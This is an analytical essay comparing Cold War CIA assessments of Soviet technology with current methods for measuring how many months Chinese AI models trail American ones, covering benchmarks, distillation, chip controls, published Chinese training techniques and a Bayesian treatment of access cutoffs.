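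Even so, some analysts found it hard to credit the Soviet bloc with good work. When American specialists examined a circuit board from the ES-1040, an East German model in the Ryad series, they found excellent craftsmanship that did not seem to copy any Western board. CIA analysts thought the designers might have overengineered the board for the sake of "engineering elegance". They may have been right, because the computer did not need such dense circuits. But they also found that the ES-1040 ran faster than the comparable IBM model and seemed to have fewer electrical problems.

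Low expectations had also misled analysts about Soviet radar. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, the CIA learned to measure the radars' beams from aircraft. The measurements showed that the radars could see low-flying aircraft much better than analysts had estimated, and the US Air Force changed its planned wartime bomber routes.

### Defending the record

Jack Matlock, the American ambassador in Moscow from 1987 to 1991, wrote in the foreword to the conference volume that intelligence on the Soviet Union was "right more often than not". He had used that intelligence in office, which makes him a better witness than most, but the CIA published the volume. The CIA had released almost 900 documents for the conference, so scholars could check judgements like his.

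The record is strongest for objects that cameras could see. In the 1950s many Americans feared that the Soviet Union was building more long-range bombers than the United States. Photographs from the U-2 spy plane showed that this "bomber gap" did not exist. They also showed a missile launch site much larger than analysts had expected, so they corrected both overestimates and underestimates. By September 1964 American satellites had photographed all 25 Soviet complexes for intercontinental missiles. Computer factories were harder to assess, because photographs taken from above do not show how many of the chips work.

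In 1959 the agencies agreed about Soviet guided missiles, but by 1964, with far more data, they disagreed about how many intercontinental missiles the Soviets had deployed and what those missiles could do. The chapter on science and technology attributes the change mainly to the additional data, which could support more interpretations.

The largest error in the forecasts of the 1980s was about Soviet politics. The 1983 analysts expected the Soviet Union to "almost certainly maintain" its heavy commitment to weapons research and to keep developing new systems into the 1990s. A special estimate in September 1986 concluded that Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, would not need to make substantial concessions on arms control in the next two years. The conference volume's chapter on Soviet politics concludes that this judgment "could not have been more wrong". By June 1988 CIA analysts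 saw a good chance that Gorbachev would cut Soviet forces without waiting for the West, and he announced such cuts that December.

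## What the gap, the computing power and the published research say about Chinese AI

In the 1980s CIA analysts measured how many years each Soviet computer came after the American product it matched. Analysts now measure the lag of Chinese AI models in months. The frontier lag is the time between the first model anywhere reaching a level of ability and the first Chinese model reaching it. Measuring it doesn't require secret intelligence, because anyone can buy access to most of the models and test them. But a six-month lag could involve a lot of copying or very little, so analysts also look at where Chinese companies get their methods, researchers and chips.

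### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. To find the Chinese lag on a given day, its researchers take the best Chinese score so far and find the last day when the best American score was no higher. They treat scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the top of the index was American, and the Chinese lag averaged seven months. The shortest lag was four months and the longest was 14, in May 2024, just before a Chinese model first passed OpenAI's GPT-4.

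Under this method the lag grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, and then it drops. By the end of December 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April, so the lag was about eight and a half months. Measuring the lag on the day a strong Chinese model appears gives one of the smallest figures in the cycle.

The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the best publicly released American models. CAISI tested it in five fields and used a scale on which a 200-point lead triples the odds of solving a task. If a Chinese model solves half the tasks, an American model 200 points ahead should solve three-quarters. V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had assessed, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier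 by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

In July Moonshot's Kimi K3 made the lag look much shorter. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, such as web page design, on Arena, a site where users vote between answers. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had "caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* But the British and American government testers, UK AISI and CAISI (2026), jointly tested K3's hacking skills and found it significantly below the newest American models.

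Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so researchers often track the best open-weight model instead of the best Chinese one. Edwards and Emberson's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026) reports an average lag of four months since January on Epoch AI's index. Their colleague Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only hacking and defence, where the best open-weight model was Zhipu's GLM-5.3. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the hacking lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. It then tested a newer Chinese model, from October, on three simulated computer networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it did about as well as an Anthropic model from June.

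| Date | Model | Field | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to December 2025 | Best Chinese model on each day | General ability | 7 months on average |
| January to May 2026 | Best open-weight model | General ability | 4 months on average |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | About 8 months |
| July 2026 | Best open-weight models | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
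| October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hacking | About 4 months |

### Why the figures disagree

Part of the difference comes from who picks the tests. Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. A company can choose benchmarks that suit its model and train on problems like those in any public test.

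Private tests remove much of that advantage, and K3 did well on one of them. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave models office tasks that no developer had seen. Its *Kimi K3* (2026) reports a score of 1543 for K3 and 1574 for Fable 5, the leader. On the usual version of this scale, a 31-point lead means judges would prefer Fable's work in about 54 of 100 comparisons.

K3 also took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Opus 4.8, although Axios had described it as 40 per cent cheaper. Both can be true if K3 costs less per token but uses many more tokens. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that all of K3's benchmark scores came from running it at maximum effort. He guessed that K3 was six months behind overall, and further behind in pre-training than in the later stages of training. Distillation helps most in those later stages, so this pattern fits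 a company that had distilled, but a company short of chips would also fall behind in pre-training first.

A gap measured in per cent is harder to interpret than one measured in months. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford University's annual AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent. If Stanford calculated this from Arena ratings, as in earlier editions, the gap is about 40 points on a rating of 1500, and users would prefer the American model's answer about 56 per cent of the time. But the zero point of the ratings is arbitrary, so adding 500 points to every model's rating would cut the gap to 2 per cent even though users' votes stayed the same.

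Index-makers also revise their scales. K3 scored 57 on Artificial Analysis' main index in July but 44 in October, according to *Aufholjagd 🐉 Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle* (Schock, 2026). The model had not become worse, so the index must have become harder. Schock put its successor, K3.1 Pro, three points behind Claude Opus 5.5, and *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) put it ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By early December, K3.1 Pro trailed the top American models by 11 to 12 points, according to *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026).

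The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same, if the frontier starts to rise faster. Epoch AI found that the top score on its index had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, the eight-point gap between open-weight and closed models in early 2026 would equal a lag of almost seven months. Edwards and Emberson counted four months, which implies that the frontier was rising by about 24 points a year. Mowshowitz made the same point about K3, writing that the lag was fewer months than before "but the months are denser now".

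Counting unreleased models can change the measured lag more than any of these choices. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but did not release it until 16 April 2025. Counting from the announcement would put the Chinese lag at the end of 2025 at more than 12 months instead of eight and a half. CAISI and Epoch AI count from public release because outsiders can't test a model before then. Chinese companies also hold models back before release, so the real lag exceeds the measured one only if American companies wait longer. American companies have had more reason to wait since they began limiting access to models that are good at hacking.

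### Signs of home-grown ability

The clearest evidence of home-grown progress is a method that a Chinese company published first and its competitors then adopted. Nobody can distil such a method, because an American model's answers do not reveal how its developers built or trained it. In *America First*, mtslive credits Chinese companies with several techniques now central to model design in American companies, though the same commentary also maintains that Kimi K3 borrowed from American models.

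In 2024 DeepSeek published two of the best-known techniques. While a model writes, the computer keeps a set of numbers in memory for every earlier token. One of the techniques, multi-head latent attention (MLA), compresses those numbers, so the same chips can handle longer texts or more users.

The other method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), simplified reinforcement learning. The model answers the same question several times and a program scores each answer. Training then strengthens the answers that did better than the group and weakens the rest. The strength of the push for answer i is

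Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ,

where rᵢ is the answer's score, r̄ is the group's average and σ is its standard deviation. If one of four answers to a maths problem is right, and scores 1 while the others score 0, the right answer gets 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Earlier methods trained a second model to predict the scores, which took more memory. The American developers of Olmo 3 used a variant of GRPO.

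Chinese companies have also published unusually full accounts of their training. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia chips. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* describes the design of Moonshot's model, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. After DeepSeek explained in January 2025 how it had trained R1 to reason, researchers at Berkeley soon reproduced the effect in a small model that learned a number game. That is good evidence that the method works without an American model's answers, though it does not prove that DeepSeek used only this method.

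Most of DeepSeek's researchers seem to be home-trained. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced about 200 researchers named on the company's papers and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China. About a quarter had at some point had an American affiliation. Carrigan found that successful nuclear states usually sent their own graduates abroad to learn, so DeepSeek depended less on foreign training than most of those programmes did.

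The number of Chinese companies with strong models is weaker evidence of home-grown progress than it seems. CAISI wrote after testing Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 that a growing number of Chinese companies were reaching the domestic frontier. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counted dozens of strong developers. One stolen secret could not explain so many good models, but distillation could help all of these companies at once, and Anthropic has accused seven of them of it.

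The case that Chinese AI is home-grown is weakest on chips. Huawei said it had trained Pangu on its own Ascend chips, but the *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had failed to train a new model on Ascend chips and gone back to Nvidia's. Some of Huawei's chips are also not fully domestic. In 2024 TechInsights, which takes chips apart to analyse them, found silicon made by Taiwan's TSMC inside one.

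### Signs of dependence

Chinese developers rely far more on foreign chips than on answers from foreign models. Nvidia designed the chips that trained DeepSeek's V3, and TSMC made them. American export controls now cover the best of these chips, but Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cited trade data suggesting that smugglers had moved about $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. He also reported research showing that China is more exposed than the United States to a disruption to the semiconductor supply chain.

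The main ideas came from America too. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) credits OpenAI and Google with modern language models, the laws that predict how performance grows with training, and reasoning models. Chinese companies learned much of this from open publications, as Soviet designers learned from American ones. They have since published important work of their own, so ideas now flow both ways.

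Chinese organisations also wrote openly about using American models' answers. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that methods of training on these answers were becoming more sophisticated. Reuters linked the practice to the chip controls. The job advertisements are useful evidence because a company has little reason to recruit for work it doesn't plan to do.

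tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, sorted the sources of Chinese ability into two lists. Domestic computing power, talent and data count as home-grown. Smuggled chips, distillation, purchased practice environments for reinforcement learning, espionage, returning researchers and the use of American models as assistants count as American-derived. Their definition of dependence is much broader than distillation, and an analyst who asks only whether China copied the answers will miss most of the list. It also puts a Chinese engineer who returns from California in the same column as a spy.

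### Ideas and computing power

If American companies have far more chips, something must explain why Chinese models are only months behind. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. In an essay, it considers three ways to make up the difference: inventing better methods, reimplementing the leaders' methods, and training on the leaders' outputs. It gives most weight to training on outputs, which might cut the computing power needed severalfold, but probably not tenfold.

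Better methods can also greatly reduce the computing power needed to train a model. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train in 2022 and 2023. DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.4 × 10²⁴, a sixth as many, and its March 2025 version scored 11 points higher. American companies also became more efficient over the same two years, so the comparison reflects progress across the whole field, not a Chinese lead.

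*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, on 4 December 2026, gave the strongest evidence for the importance of ideas. He wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in models' abilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outsiders had usually overestimated the number.

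Outsiders' estimates of computing power can mislead an analyst about copying. If they estimate that an American model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and a similar Chinese one took 10²⁵, the Chinese company seems to have used a thirtieth of the computing power, which is hard to believe without copying. But if the American model really took 6 × 10²⁵, the Chinese company used a sixth as much, and good engineering might explain most of the difference.

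Kaplan's account supports the home-grown view less clearly than this suggests. If ideas matter most, a few leaked sentences can be worth more than a shipment of chips, and Toner warned the Senate that such leaks are hard to detect. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need chips to find out which ideas work. Epoch AI reported that MiniMax and Zhipu use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs. Companies simply following a stolen recipe would not need so many experiments.

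### Two readings of a steady lag

Analysts who think Chinese progress is mainly home-grown can point out that the lag has remained a matter of months for more than two years, despite tighter chip controls and a tenfold difference in spending. Competitors have also adopted Chinese methods. A short lag is possible without copying data. Several companies released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, and an academic team came close to reproducing Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months. These teams knew it could be done, read what was public and worked out the rest. Epoch AI assumed that a training run might take three months, so a company that began the day after an American release would be at least three months behind.

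Analysts who think Chinese AI is mainly dependent on American work have a good case. No Chinese model led Epoch AI's index between 2023 and 2025. A country that copies would always trail by roughly the time copying takes, but one developing its own path would be expected to lead occasionally, at least for a few weeks. The lag also seems largest in pre-training and hacking, where American models' answers helped least. Chinese companies also opened tens of thousands of allegedly fraudulent accounts to reach Claude, and they would hardly have gone to that trouble for data they did not need.

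The shortage of chips weakens the argument that Chinese companies must be copying because they have never led, since a company with a tenth of the computing power might stay behind even with equal talent. The trouble companies took to reach Claude shows that the data they got from it were worth something, but Soviet officials also paid for documents that their institutes never used.

The two groups make different predictions about what would happen if American companies really cut off access:

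| | Mainly dependent | Mainly home-grown |
|---|---|---|
| Overall lag | Widens within one or two model generations | Rises briefly, if at all |
| Coding and tool use, the main targets of distillation | Fall back further than other skills | Move with other skills |
| Spending on chips and human-written examples | Rises without restoring the old lag | Replaces the lost answers |
| If American companies also slowed their own research | Chinese progress slows too | Chinese models catch up |

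The last row is the question tilmanr and Schaeffer wanted analysts to ask, because American companies that agree to slow down need to know whether a rival would overtake them. Losing chips would also widen the lag, so a wider lag would not by itself be evidence about distillation. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, raised the possibility that export controls, immature Chinese chips and the crackdown on distillation could together cause a nine-month lag. If that happens, it will be hard to tell which of the three was responsible.

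### Cutoffs so far

American companies have already restricted access several times, but never completely. OpenAI blocked API access from China in July 2024, and China's lag did not return to the 14 months it had been that May. But Microsoft kept selling OpenAI's models to businesses in China through its own cloud service, so some customers only had to change supplier.

OpenAI's decision to hide reasoning text is a better test. When it released its first reasoning models in September 2024, it showed users only a summary of the reasoning. Developers could collect the answers but not the long chains of thought that help a student model most. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which scored 139 on Epoch AI's index, between OpenAI's o1-mini of September (137) and the full o1 of December (143).

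The result favours home-grown ability, with reservations. Rawat and colleagues found that o1 ranked near the top of the possible sources for R1, although their method works badly when it has only final answers. If users found ways to make o1 reveal its reasoning, that reasoning was not really hidden. DeepSeek still benefited from knowing that such a model was possible.

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based. Open-weight models trailed by an average of three months in Epoch AI's October 2025 study and by four in the first months of 2026. The dependent view predicts a wider gap, but one month is a small increase, and American models were improving unusually fast at the time. More importantly, Anthropic's own logs show that Chinese developers kept using Claude on a large scale, so the ban changed how they got access more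 than whether they had it.

In October 2026 Anthropic reported safeguards that it said removed most of the data available to distillers. These may be the first real cutoff, but they cover only one supplier. K3.1 Pro came out that same month, so its good results are weak evidence about the safeguards' effect.

Chip controls have leaked in the same way. American officials first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and the lag has since shrunk. Chinese companies bought chips before the rules took effect, and later bought weaker versions that Nvidia designed to comply, rented chips abroad or used smuggled ones. Epoch AI thought the lag had not changed much because the difference in computing power had probably not changed much by April 2026 either. It thought the lag was unlikely to narrow much over the next two to three years, and warned that the very large data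 centres American companies are building could widen the difference in computing power. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief executive, had already suggested the gap might be "actually widening".

### How much a cutoff should change an analyst's mind

An invented example shows how much an analyst can learn from an unchanged lag. Suppose the analyst begins by thinking that "mainly dependent" and "mainly home-grown" are equally likely. American companies then cut off access, and a year later the lag is the same. The analyst judges that this had a probability of 0.2 if progress was mainly dependent and 0.6 if it was mainly home-grown. By Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of these probabilities:

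1/1 × 0.6/0.2 = 3/1.

The odds are now 3 to 1 that the progress is home-grown, a probability of 75 per cent. If the lag had grown instead, the probability of that result would be 0.8 if the progress were dependent and 0.4 if it were home-grown, and the odds would be 2 to 1 for dependent.

That calculation assumes the cutoff worked. If it did not, nothing changed for the Chinese companies, and an unchanged lag is equally likely on both views, with a probability of, say, 0.6. If c is the probability that access was cut, the probability of an unchanged lag is 0.2c + 0.6(1 − c) under the dependent view and still 0.6 under the home-grown view.

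| Chance that access was really cut | Probability of an unchanged lag if mainly dependent | Odds for home-grown | Probability of home-grown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.20 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 2.5 to 1 | 71% |
| 50% | 0.40 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 25% | 0.50 | 1.2 to 1 | 55% |
| 0% | 0.60 | 1 to 1 | 50% |

The Anthropic ban of 2025 belongs near the bottom of the table. An analyst who treated it as complete would become far too confident. Several leaky cutoffs can't substitute for a good one if the companies got round all of them by the same route, because the analyst would be counting the same failure repeatedly.

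Measuring too early has a similar effect. A company that loses access today may still have saved answers to train on, and its next model may be nearly finished. If, on the dependent view, the lag has a 0.5 probability of being unchanged after three months, then seeing no change moves the odds only to 1.2 to 1, even after a perfect cutoff. The first informative models after the October 2026 safeguards will probably be those that Chinese companies start training in 2027.
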